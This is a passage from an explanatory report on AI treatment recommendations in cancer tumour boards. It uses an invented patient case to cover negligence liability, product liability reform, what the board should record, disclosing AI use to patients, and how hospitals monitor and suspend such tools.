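| AI right | The patient may still suffer a side effect, but would need to prove some other failure, such as poor consent | The patient must prove that rejecting the advice was negligent and that following it would have prevented the harm |
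| AI wrong | The patient must prove that competent clinicians would have noticed the problem, or that someone else was at fault | The AI's mistake causes no injury, and the clinicians answer for the treatment they chose instead |

### When the clinicians follow wrong advice

Suppose Mrs Hall becomes seriously ill after her oncologist orders capecitabine without a new kidney test. Her lawyers would ask whether any responsible oncologist would have started the drug based on a result from before her operation and recent illness. Experts would probably say no, because checking kidney function before capecitabine is routine. The AI's reassuring summary would then be a poor defence. Causation would be fairly easy to prove, since a new test would have revealed the problem. A US jury would probably hear much the same evidence.

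The AI might instead make a mistake that no competent clinician could have detected, such as misinterpreting a complicated genetic file. If the board had good reason to rely on the tool, its members may not have been negligent. Mrs Hall would then need to prove that the hospital chose or tested the tool badly, or that the developer was at fault. If she could prove neither, she would get no compensation, a possibility that receives less attention than the risk to doctors but is worse for the patient.

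To win a negligence claim against the developer, the patient would have to show that it owed her a duty of care and designed, tested or maintained the software carelessly. In the kidney example, she could argue that the developer should have displayed the date of the result. The developer would reply that the hospital never gave the software the new result, and that her oncologist should have ordered another test.

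Under the US learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. An AI developer could try to use this defence if its instructions told clinicians to check kidney function themselves. US courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

Software companies can still face claims that their products led clinicians into error. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim against a company whose software doctors used to enter hospital orders. A patient's family alleged that the software's confusing design had left the patient without continuous oxygen monitoring after surgery. The case did not, however, involve software that recommended treatment.

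### When the clinicians reject correct advice

If the AI had found Mrs Hall's new kidney result and advised against capecitabine, an oncologist who ordered it anyway would find the decision very hard to defend. The warning would be strong evidence that the oncologist knew, or should have known, about the danger. Rejecting the AI's advice is not in itself a breach of duty, so the negligence would lie in giving the drug to a patient whose kidneys were failing.

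Most disagreements are less clear. Suppose Mrs Hall's kidneys recover, the AI recommends adding oxaliplatin, and her oncologist decides against it because of her age. Many oncologists would do the same, so the decision would probably pass the Bolam test even if her cancer returned and the AI's plan would have been better.

She would also have trouble proving causation. Imagine that 40 of 100 patients like her relapse without the extra drug and 30 relapse with it. The drug would have saved only 10 of the 40 who relapsed:

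10 / 40 = 25%

English law requires the patient to show that the drug would more likely than not have prevented her relapse, and a 25% chance is well short of that. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a man for the reduced chance of a cure after a doctor's negligence delayed his cancer diagnosis. Some US states do compensate patients for a lost chance, so a court there could decide the same case differently.

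Lawton and colleagues write that a doctor who rejected an AI's advice would carry a "burden of justification". Cross-examination might feel that way, but the legal burden of proof still rests with the patient, and the doctor does not have to prove that the AI was wrong.

The standard of care may change. If an AI became a routine and well-tested part of colon cancer care, experts might say that a responsible board would consult it, or at least consider its warnings. Lawton and colleagues suggest reconsidering standards of care if AI materially affects best practice. For now, such a change is a prediction about what experts and judges will accept.

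### When the advice is right, or the clinicians reject a mistake

A treatment can harm a patient even when the AI and the board were both right to recommend it. If Mrs Hall's kidneys were healthy and capecitabine still caused severe diarrhoea, she could not win a claim simply by proving that the drug had made her ill, but she might have a claim if nobody had warned her of the risk. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), UK doctors have had to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. It remains unsettled whether a patient's consent is valid if she does not know that an AI was used.

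A patient usually has no claim over a wrong recommendation that her oncologist rejected, because the error did not injure her. If the oncologist replaced capecitabine with an infusion and she developed an infection from the line, a court would judge the choice and care of the infusion as it would in any other case.

### Whom do mock jurors blame?

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting it and giving standard care. Lawton and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that jurors find it more reasonable for doctors to accept even non-standard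 AI advice than to reject it, which goes further than the experiment's main finding.

Doctors might have expected standard care to protect them in both situations. The result suggests that jurors may treat the AI's advice as a reason to depart from usual practice. That could encourage doctors to follow personalised recommendations, whether good or bad.

In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), more than 1,300 US adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. An AI that correctly disagrees with a doctor may therefore make the doctor look more careless, even if the scan is equally hard to read.

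These participants judged short written cases, without hearing expert witnesses or debating a verdict with other jurors. The results are also of limited use in England, where judges normally decide clinical negligence claims without a jury. Neither experiment involved a tumour board, and jurors might be more forgiving of a doctor if several specialists had agreed to reject the AI's plan.

### The liability sink argument

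Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that English law makes the clinician the easiest person to blame. A patient who alleges ordinary negligence can rely on familiar medical evidence, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. To sue the developer for a defective product, the patient must find a defect in complicated software and prove that it caused the injury, which may require expensive experts.

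The clinician or hospital can then ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 Act. But they must first show that the developer is itself liable for the injury, so they face the same problems of proof as the patient. The developer may also have excluded such contributions in its contract. The clinician and hospital could therefore bear the whole loss even if the software was a major cause of it.

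Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before impact. The comparison doesn't fit a tumour board very well, because Mrs Hall's oncologist has days to repeat a blood test. A fairer comparison would be with a clinician who has to approve dozens of long AI summaries in an afternoon and can't open the records behind them.

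The consequences of "absorbing liability" also differ between countries. A state indemnity scheme covers NHS trusts for clinical negligence, so an employed oncologist would not normally pay Mrs Hall's damages. But a trust is vicariously liable only if an employee is found to be at fault. The oncologist could face an investigation by the General Medical Council, which licenses UK doctors, and considerable distress. American doctors more often depend on their own or their employer's malpractice insurance, and a claim can raise the premiums.

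Lawton and colleagues want a reform called "Clinician responsibility plus", described in their later report on Shared CAIRE, before hospitals use tools that recommend treatments. Clinicians would remain responsible, but developers and others would share liability for what they control. Lawton and colleagues expect this to put pressure on the people best placed to improve a badly designed system.

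Clinicians who keep the final say should arguably keep the duty that goes with it. Mrs Hall's oncologist can examine her, ask about her recent illness and refuse to prescribe. If the law excused the oncologist whenever an AI had given advice, limiting the AI to an advisory role would be a much weaker safeguard. Patients would also lose the defendant they can most easily identify.

Lawton and colleagues do not propose exempting clinicians from liability, which is all this reply refutes. The oncologist's duty to check the kidneys is compatible with the developer's duty to show when the test took place. If both were negligent and caused the same injury, English law would generally let Mrs Hall recover all her damages from either and leave them to divide the cost between them.

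The case for delaying recommendations until the law changes is weaker, because a summary like Mrs Hall's raises the same legal problem without recommending anything.

### Can the patient sue the developer?

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But Lawton and colleagues conclude that software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Act. They add that courts assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so the Act is hard to use against a model that became worse after an update. Producers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

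The EU has rewritten the 1985 directive on which the UK Act rests. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and changes several things for patients:

- Software, including AI, is a product whether or not it comes with hardware.
- A developer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from something the developer still controls, such as an update.
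- A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
- A mistake by someone else, such as a doctor, does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient.

The patient must still show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If Mrs Hall lived in the EU, she could argue that a summary for a busy cancer board should never present an old kidney result without its date. The developer could answer that the hospital had ignored its instructions. A hospital that substantially modifies a tool outside the developer's control can take on a manufacturer's liability, which is a reason for caution about retraining a model locally.

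The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. Patients in a state that misses the deadline would face real problems, because they generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Tools on the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the older rules.

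The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over negligence involving AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals.

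Lawton and colleagues point out that the EU's product liability reforms do not apply in the UK after Brexit. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, announced a review of the 1987 Act in 2025, partly because of digital products and AI. Until Parliament changes the Act, a patient in Leeds could find it much harder to sue the developer than a patient in Lyon would, even if the same software caused the same injury.

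### What can a contract change?

A hospital can share the risk without waiting for Parliament to act. It can ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the hospital for certain losses. This settles how the hospital and the developer divide those losses. Mrs Hall can still sue the hospital, and her oncologist may not benefit from the indemnity unless the contract also covers staff.

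A developer's indemnity that covers only copyright claims would not help the hospital if the software injured a patient, and one with a low cap might not cover a lifetime of care. The developer might also refuse to pay if a clinician had failed to "review" the output. The hospital should have the contract define "review", because the developer could otherwise argue that a clinician who read the summary without opening the original records had not reviewed the output.

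The contract should also cover mistakes that the developer introduces in later versions of the model, and require the developer to carry enough insurance to pay claims, since a single large one could bankrupt a small company. Lawton and colleagues describe a broader proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pay into a shared insurance scheme for injuries involving AI. This could avoid some disputes between them over who caused an injury, but if everyone paid the same premium regardless of their record, a careless developer would have less reason to improve its software.

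## What should the board record about an AI recommendation?

If Mrs Hall becomes ill on capecitabine, her family, her GP and perhaps a court will want to know why she received it. They will need a record of what the AI showed the board, which facts it used and what the members thought of it, because a note that the board "used AI" would hardly help them.

This information belongs in three records, which have different writers and readers.

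| Record | Purpose | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's clinical record | To guide her care and explain decisions about it | The treating clinician and other staff; the board adds its recommendation | Her clinicians and the patient |
| Board's minutes | To show what the meeting recommended and who must act | The coordinator, with the chair's approval | Board members and hospital auditors |
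| Technical log | To show what the software did and when | The software | The hospital's IT and safety staff, and the developer |

The log may show that a recommendation appeared at 14:32 and stayed on the screen for 50 seconds, but not whether anyone read it. The minutes may name a drug without mentioning that an AI proposed it. The clinical record needs only the few facts that explain the decision, plus a reference number for the matching log entry. Copying the whole log into Mrs Hall's clinical record could make her kidney result hard to find among hundreds of lines of software events.

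The hospital also has to save the output as the board saw it. Running the case again later may not reproduce it, since an LLM can answer the same question differently and the developer may have replaced the model. Partly for this reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) calls for hospitals to record the model version.

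### Which fields explain a decision?

The same review, which draws on 53 publications about AI and surgery, suggests a useful minimum for the record. When software makes a prediction about a particular patient, the record should identify the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation. The interpretation is especially valuable because clinicians can provide one as easily when they agree with the AI as when they disagree.

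Koliou and colleagues call for a fuller record as the software gains influence over treatment. For a risk estimate, they would add the origin of the input data, the model version and the uncertainty. For software that ranks treatments, they would also add the basis of the ranking and its effect on the decision. The most influential function in use determines how much to record, so an AI that both summarises Mrs Hall's case and proposes her chemotherapy needs the fullest record. This scheme is the reviewers' consensus and has not been formally validated. It also concerns surgeons talking to patients, so it leaves out matters specific to a board, such as dissent.

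In their framework for drug treatment, Rose and colleagues would document every override, modification, error and adverse event.

The law requires less detail. English regulations require hospitals to keep an accurate, complete and contemporaneous record of each patient's care, including decisions about treatment. The General Medical Council expects doctors' notes to show what they told the patient and who wrote the entry. These rules apply whether or not the board uses AI. The EU AI Act requires logs of events in the software, but this duty doesn't cover the board's reasons.

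In the table below, "law" means the English regulations, and "advice" means professional guidance or a published proposal. "Inference" marks a field that follows from the problems in Mrs Hall's case and not from a particular law or paper.

| Field | Where it belongs | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, model version and guideline edition | Log and clinical record | Advice (Koliou and colleagues) |
| Input data and their source | Log | Advice (Koliou and colleagues) |
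| Date of each decisive input | All three | Inference |
| Output as shown, with its uncertainty and limitations | Log and clinical record | Advice (Koliou and colleagues) |
| When the board saw it, and whether it already had a provisional plan | Log and minutes | Inference |
| Who checked it, and against which original records | Minutes | Inference |
| Whether the board accepted, modified, rejected or deferred it | Minutes and clinical record | Advice (Rose and colleagues); "deferred" is an inference |
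| Reason for that response | Minutes and clinical record | Advice (Koliou and colleagues) |
| Dissent | Minutes | Inference |
| Final plan | Minutes and clinical record | Law |
| Who signed, and when | Minutes and clinical record | Advice (General Medical Council) |
| What the clinician told the patient | Clinical record | Advice (General Medical Council) |

Here is how the entry might look if Mrs Hall's pharmacist had noticed the date of her kidney test. Both the patient and the tool are invented.

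| Field | Entry for Mrs Hall |
|---|---|
| Question | Which chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer? |
| Tool | Colorectal assistant, version 4.2, run 1187; ESMO guideline, edition loaded 1 September 2026 |
| Decisive inputs | Two positive lymph nodes (pathology, 11 September); no distant spread (CT, 20 August); creatinine clearance 75 ml/min (24 August) |
| Output | "Offer capecitabine"; no warning of uncertainty |
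| Main limitations | No access to other hospitals' results; few patients over 70 in local testing |
| Time shown | 14:32, after the board had provisionally agreed on chemotherapy |
| Checked by | Pharmacist, against the laboratory system |
| Response | Deferred |
| Reason | Kidney result is 49 days old; the board's limit is 14 |
| Dissent | Surgeon would recommend capecitabine now and leave the test to the clinic |
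| Board's plan | Chemotherapy; choose the drug after a new kidney test; oncologist to ask about recent illness |
| Signed | Chair, 12 October 2026, 14:36 |
| Added by oncologist, 15 October | Patient reports hospital admission on 2 October. Creatinine clearance now 26. Did not order capecitabine. Told patient that software had suggested it and why we waited. Case returns to board on 26 October |

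A shorter note, such as "AI output reviewed, await bloods", could have led to the same treatment. But someone reading it later could not tell whether the AI had a wrong kidney result, an old one or none, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

The oncologist adds the news from the clinic as a separate, dated entry and does not change the board's entry. If staff could rewrite the board's entry, they might, even with good intentions, make it look as though the board had known about the admission.

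### Why record acceptances as well as rejections?

If a hospital asks for a reason only when the board rejects the AI's advice, rejecting the advice takes longer than accepting it. Rejecting also creates a written statement that a lawyer can challenge, while accepting does not. A patient representative who advised Lawton and colleagues thought that clinicians "wouldn't have much grounds" for blaming anyone else if the hospital recorded everything. Doctors who believe this have a reason to choose whichever option leaves a shorter written record.

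If the board recorded its reasons only when it rejected a recommendation, the records would also miss the most dangerous cases, in which the board accepted a wrong recommendation. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the board overrode 115 recommendations and followed 885, of which 30 were wrong. The hospital would have no record of why the board accepted those 30.

A board that had to justify every acceptance of an AI recommendation would soon resort to stock phrases such as "agree with AI". It would do better to record one fact that a member checked, such as "kidney test of 12 October seen", because this takes only a few words and a colleague can verify it.

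When the board departs from the AI's plan, a short list of reasons would cover most cases, with a line of free text for the rest:

- A result was wrong, missing or out of date.
- The AI did not account for another illness or earlier treatment.
- The plan was unsafe or contradicted the guideline.
- The board preferred another reasonable option.
- The patient wanted something else.

The hospital needs to distinguish between the board's reasons for rejecting an AI recommendation because only some of them point to a fault in the tool. If Mrs Hall's kidneys were healthy but she had trouble swallowing tablets, the board might choose an infusion instead. The AI's plan could still have been sound given the information it had.

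From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve professionals' ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). An earlier draft also required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI's output, but the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that lawmakers had deleted this requirement by July.

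A companion bill, California Legislature's *CA AB2575*, would have required hospitals to tell the tool's users in writing that staff who care directly for patients may override it. The governor vetoed it on 30 September, the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac notes that the bill also dealt with protection for clinicians who override such tools. A Californian hospital could still give the written notice voluntarily. The notice, together with records of how the hospital's boards respond to the AI, would help show that the hospital had taken reasonable steps.

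### What does a full record cost?

A board that spends three minutes on each of 40 patients meets for two hours. If filling in the record by hand took another minute per patient, it would add 40 minutes to the meeting, and most boards would either skip it or cut the discussion.

Software can fill in most of the fields, because it already has the version, the inputs, the output and the time. The coordinator then adds the board's response and the reason. Suppose this takes 10 seconds for every patient, plus 30 seconds for each of the 8 whose AI plans the board changes or defers:

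40 × 10 + 8 × 30 = 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes

The times are guesses, which a hospital could replace by timing a few meetings. Even 11 minutes is enough to discuss three or four more patients. Some of the work can be done before the meeting. For example, a pharmacist who checks kidney results the day before can record the check then.

Software can automatically record that a pharmacist opened the laboratory page, but not whether she noticed the date on it. If someone enters a new fact during the discussion and the recommendation changes, the log has to keep both versions of the recommendation. Staff may resent a system that records how long each of them looks at a case, so the hospital should tell them in advance who can see these records and why.

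A hospital could go further and have an LLM write the minutes from a recording. This would save more time, but the LLM might write "the board considered kidney function" when nobody had mentioned it, because minutes of such cases usually contain a sentence like that. The chair should therefore supply the reason for the decision personally and check the rest before signing. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* already requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

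### How can a record show which parts came from AI?

Suppose the AI's phrase "kidney function normal" ends up in a letter to Mrs Hall's GP. Months later, another hospital's software might read the letter and treat the phrase as a doctor's finding. A label that stays with the data and marks it as AI-generated would help prevent this.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the most widely used modern standard for exchanging health records, can already carry much of what a board needs to record. Its Provenance record shows who or what produced a piece of data, when, and from which sources. It can name the software as the author and a clinician as the verifier. HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, includes a label in its vocabulary for information that an AI has asserted, and has been drafting a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, on how to use these features together.

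FHIR would also help with the weakness in Mrs Hall's summary. It stores the time a test result applies to separately from the time the laboratory released it. Software that receives her kidney result in this form can therefore display the date the result applies to, although the standard can't guarantee that developers will make it do so.

Labels work only if the sending and receiving systems both preserve them, and they are lost when someone copies a sentence into an ordinary letter. A hospital can guard against this by putting the label's essential details in the text itself, for example "AI summary: creatinine clearance 75 on 24 August". The label should also name any clinician who checked the statement, because "AI-generated" on its own leaves the next reader unsure whether anyone did.

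### Should clinicians tell the patient about the AI?

Koliou and colleagues separate three questions that people often treat as one, "consent for medical AI": whether the patient validly agreed to the treatment, whether the AI's part in the advice matters to her decision, and whether the hospital may lawfully use her data. Mrs Hall could be content with her chemotherapy and still object to the hospital sending her records to an outside company.

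They propose disclosing the AI's part in the advice in proportion to its influence. A hospital need not tell each patient that software corrected the grammar in an approved leaflet, but it should tell her in plain language if an AI estimated her personal risk or ranked her treatments. By this test, the hospital should tell Mrs Hall that an AI proposed capecitabine.

Lawton and colleagues would leave most disclosure to the clinician. They argue that doctors already use risk calculators and scoring systems without mentioning them, and that patients can give informed consent if they understand the clinical reasons for a recommendation. Talking about software may also distract from the conversation. One obstetrician felt that telling a patient "the computer says this" was "not really good medical care".

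Some doctors in simulations by Lawton and colleagues showed patients the AI's risk figures and found this helpful. These examples come from scenarios in which the AI's output agreed with clinical guidance, which suggests a weakness in letting doctors decide when to mention the AI. If they mention it mainly when it supports them, patients will hear about its successes but seldom about its mistakes.

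Some evidence supports doctors' worry about patients' reactions. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomised UK experiment in which people judged a written consent conversation. Only 59.5% were satisfied when the researchers attributed the conversation to AI, compared with more than 93% when they attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or surgeon. But the result also suggests that AI's involvement matters to patients, which is a reason to tell them about it. The AI in that experiment held the conversation itself, so people might mind less about an AI that advised a board.

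For tumour boards, the two positions are closer than they look. Lawton and colleagues make an exception for critical uses, which surely include choosing chemotherapy. Some of the actors who played patients asked to be told about AI in decisions that were "such a big life event". Lawton and colleagues also want hospitals to publicise their use of AI and give patients a contact for questions. They add that, according to the UK's data protection regulator, a decision still falls under the rules on solely automated decisions if a clinician merely rubber-stamps the AI's recommendation, so the hospital should disclose the AI's use.

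The disclosure can be short. Mrs Hall's oncologist might say that software had suggested capecitabine based on a kidney test done before her operation, and that the board wanted a new test first. She can request a copy of her records under data protection law, and finding a recommendation there that nobody had mentioned would probably trouble her more than hearing about it in clinic.

### Disclosure laws in Texas and California

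Since 1 September 2025, S.B. 1188 has required Texas practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending treatment based on a patient's medical record. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* (2025) lists no later amendment. The law makes no exception for advice that the doctor rejects, so a Texas doctor who kept quiet about a rejected recommendation, as one obstetrician did in Shared CAIRE, could be breaking the law.

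The law does not make clear whether every board member who used the AI must tell Mrs Hall or whether her oncologist can do so for all of them. A tool that only summarises records may not count as diagnostic. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, adds that the law does not specify how doctors should make the disclosure. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 if the violator knowingly used health information for financial gain.

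A second Texas law, the Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a provider that uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" to give the patient a disclosure by the first day of that service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure is a notice that the person is interacting with an AI, but Mrs Hall never interacts with her board's tool. Pierce reads the duty as covering patients who do interact with one. Still, the wording on treatment is broad enough that a cautious hospital would notify everyone. It could do so with a link to a web page, but Mrs Hall would learn nothing about her own case from it.

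California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* requires communications to patients about their clinical information to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human if generative AI produced them. The state still listed this as existing law in August 2026. The rule does not cover advice that an AI gives to a board. Under California Health and Safety Code's *Section § 1339.75*, a letter from an LLM explaining Mrs Hall's chemotherapy to her would need the disclaimer unless a licensed professional had "read and reviewed" it.

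Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) notes that it is unclear how much review this exemption requires. A hospital that relies on the exemption should at least record who read the letter, when, and what they corrected. An oncologist who compared the letter with Mrs Hall's latest blood test would have a much stronger claim to have reviewed it than one who glanced at the first paragraph before sending it.

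## Who monitors the AI in use, and what do they measure?

The record of Mrs Hall's case shows why she did not receive capecitabine, but not whether the AI often relies on old kidney results. To find that out, someone at the hospital has to compare many patients' records. Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off if the findings are bad.

Patients are unlikely to report problems with the AI. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm from medical care but seldom see the AI tools a hospital uses. Mrs Hall could report that capecitabine had made her ill, but she would not know to mention the AI unless her oncologist had told her about it.

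### What accreditors and professional societies recommend

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops guidance with hospitals and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to name the people who monitor AI tools locally and to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. It sets no interval for these checks and no threshold for action, so one hospital could follow it by checking a tumour board tool every week and another by checking it twice a year.

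In June 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme covers five areas, including monitoring, and does not certify individual products. A certificate would therefore show that the hospital where Mrs Hall's board meets has a monitoring process, but not that the board's colorectal tool is accurate.

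A panel of 20 experts agreed on *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), which treats tools for clinicians separately from tools for patients. A survey from Luxembourg, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, describes the guidance as covering suitable uses, verification of outputs, data protection and documentation. Clinicians can correct individual outputs as they verify them, but someone has to collect those corrections to monitor the tool for recurring errors, such as the same fact missing from summaries every week.

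### Who watches what?

Joyce and colleagues recommend that every tool have a clinical owner, who knows the work it affects, and a technology owner, even if the hospital bought it from a company. They also recommend separating the team that introduces a tool from the team that oversees it, because people who have worked to introduce a tool may be slow to conclude that it doesn't work. The Digital Medicine Society also recommends a named steward for each model and a safety board that can pause, recalibrate or retire it.

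In the table below, "law" means EU law and "guidance" means a published recommendation. "Synthesis" means an arrangement that no single source prescribes, but that combines several recommendations or follows from Mrs Hall's case.

| Role | What they watch | How often | What they may do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case presenter | Missing, old or wrong facts in the AI's input and summary | Every case | Correct the facts and run the tool again, or present the case without it | Synthesis |
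| Board chair | Overrides, dissent, and whether members form a plan before seeing the AI's | Every case | Set the AI's output aside for one case or a whole meeting | Synthesis |
| Treating clinician | The patient's current condition, side effects, and errors that emerge in clinic | Every visit | Reject the recommendation; report harm or a near miss | Law for the power to reject; synthesis for the rest |
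| Clinical safety lead | Incident reports and the reasons for overrides | Same day for serious reports, weekly for others | Suspend the tool immediately | Guidance (Dennstädt and colleagues) for the power to suspend; synthesis for the intervals |
| IT team | Data connections, software version, response times and logs | Automatic checks every day | Disconnect the tool after a technical failure; restore the previous version | Law for keeping logs; synthesis for the rest |
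| Hospital AI committee | All the measures, including results by patient group | Monthly for reported problems, quarterly for everything, and before each update | Approve, restrict, suspend or retire the tool; decide when it restarts | Guidance (Dennstädt and colleagues; Pan and colleagues); synthesis for restarting |
| Developer | Faults and incidents at all hospitals that use the tool | Continuously | Warn users, correct the fault or withdraw the product | Law, if the tool is a medical device |

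This division broadly makes people answerable for what they can control, but with the work split seven ways, each party may assume that another is watching. The hospital should therefore assign each measure to a named person and, as Joyce and colleagues advise, reassign the duty when that person changes jobs. In a small hospital one doctor may hold several roles, but the person who championed the tool should not be the only one judging it.

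### Who can switch the tool off?

One clinician with good reason for concern should be able to suspend an AI tool immediately. Restarting it should require the committee's approval, based on evidence that the problem is fixed. The person with the power to suspend the tool also needs a deputy who can do so when they are away.

In a hypothetical breast cancer example by Dennstädt and colleagues, an "AI Clinical Lead" can immediately turn off the system's recommendations so that it only displays data. Mrs Hall's hospital would need to be able to turn off the summary as well, because display-only mode would remove the words "Offer capecitabine" but leave the summary with her old kidney result on the screen.

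Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the developer and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk. These duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Under the Act, each hospital decides who orders a suspension.

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan in advance how staff will work without the tool. A tumour board can go back to meeting as it did before if someone still knows how to prepare 40 cases by hand and has time to do it. The hospital also has to look for patients already affected by the fault. If it suspended the tool because of Mrs Hall's case, the safety lead could use the log to find everyone whose recommendation was based on a kidney result more than 14 days old, and ask their oncologists to check them that day.

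### How do errors reach the people who can fix them?

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary form for reporting safety incidents. When someone flags an event, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. They work with the tool's clinical and technical owners to find the cause, and they record events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. This is sensible because staff don't have to learn a second reporting system. Joyce and colleagues give no figures on how well it works, and one of them works in Duke's AI governance programme.

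A flag helps only if the person filling in the form suspects the AI was involved. A nurse who reports that a patient has severe diarrhoea on capecitabine may not know that an AI proposed the drug. The hospital could find some of these cases by automatically matching the names in its incident reports to those in the tool's log.

Mrs Hall's case is a near miss, since her oncologist discovered the kidney problem before ordering the drug. Near misses are more common than injuries, so a hospital can learn from them sooner. Pan and colleagues suggest sorting AI incidents by cause, without blaming individuals. Their categories are interface problems, human factors, mismatches in data or workflow, and model errors. Mrs Hall's case combines a data problem (no access to the other hospital's results) with an interface problem (no date on the summary), and a newer LLM would not fix either of them.

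US hospitals must also report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer if a medical device may have contributed to it. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents with their devices to the authorities. The US rule does not apply to a tumour board tool that falls outside the definition of a device. In that case, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals share the incident voluntarily and without identifying details, for example through a patient safety organisation, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals.

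Contracts can fill part of the gap. Dennstädt and colleagues describe a hypothetical contract that requires the developer to explain the root cause of any high-priority incident within 48 hours. Two days may be too short to explain an LLM's mistake reliably, and a rushed developer may offer a plausible but unreliable explanation. A hospital might benefit more if the developer had to warn other users within 48 hours and provide a full analysis later.

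### What should the hospital measure?

| Measure | Definition | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input completeness | Share of cases in which the tool had every required fact, none older than the board's limit | A form with no blank fields may still contain old results |
| Discordance rate | Share of cases in which the board's plan, made before seeing the AI's, differs from it | Either plan may be the better one |
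| Override rate | Share of the AI's recommendations that clinicians reject or change | It can fall for good or bad reasons |
| Overrides judged right | Share of overrides that independent reviewers later consider correct | It ignores the recommendations that clinicians accepted |
| Plan changes | Share of patients whose plan changes within, say, 30 days and six months, with the reason | A new scan or the patient's wishes can change a good plan |
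| Harm reports | Injuries and near misses per 100 cases, by severity | A rise may mean that staff have become better at reporting |
| Results by patient group | Each of the above by age, sex, ethnicity, cancer stage and earlier treatment | Small groups produce unstable percentages |

Discordance and overrides are easy to confuse. Suppose a board's provisional plan differs from the AI's for 20 of 100 patients, and the board keeps its own plan for 12 of them after seeing the AI's. The discordance rate is 20% and the override rate is 12%. The AI's plan changed the board's decision in the other 8 cases, for better or worse, so reviewers should examine them all. A board that sees the AI's plan from the start can't identify these patients, which is another reason to record a provisional plan first.

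Pan and colleagues would also monitor how often clinicians bypass safeguards and how burdensome they find them. A tumour board should count the eligible patients for whom nobody used the tool, because if members use it only for straightforward cases, every other measure will look better than it should.

Results by patient group can reveal problems that don't show in the overall figure. The tool in the invented example was trained mainly on data from North American and European patients, so the hospital tracks how often it agrees with the board in each patient group. Dennstädt and colleagues also imagine that after a year the hospital discovers the tool has gaps for patients who have had immunotherapy. However, lower agreement in one group may be due to the board's mistakes rather than the AI's.

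### Does a falling override rate mean the AI is improving?

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the board overrode 115 of the AI's recommendations, or 11.5%. Suppose the rate drops to 7.6% the following year. Two very different changes could explain it:

| | First year | Second year, better AI | Second year, less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of these the board catches | 70% | 70% | 40% |
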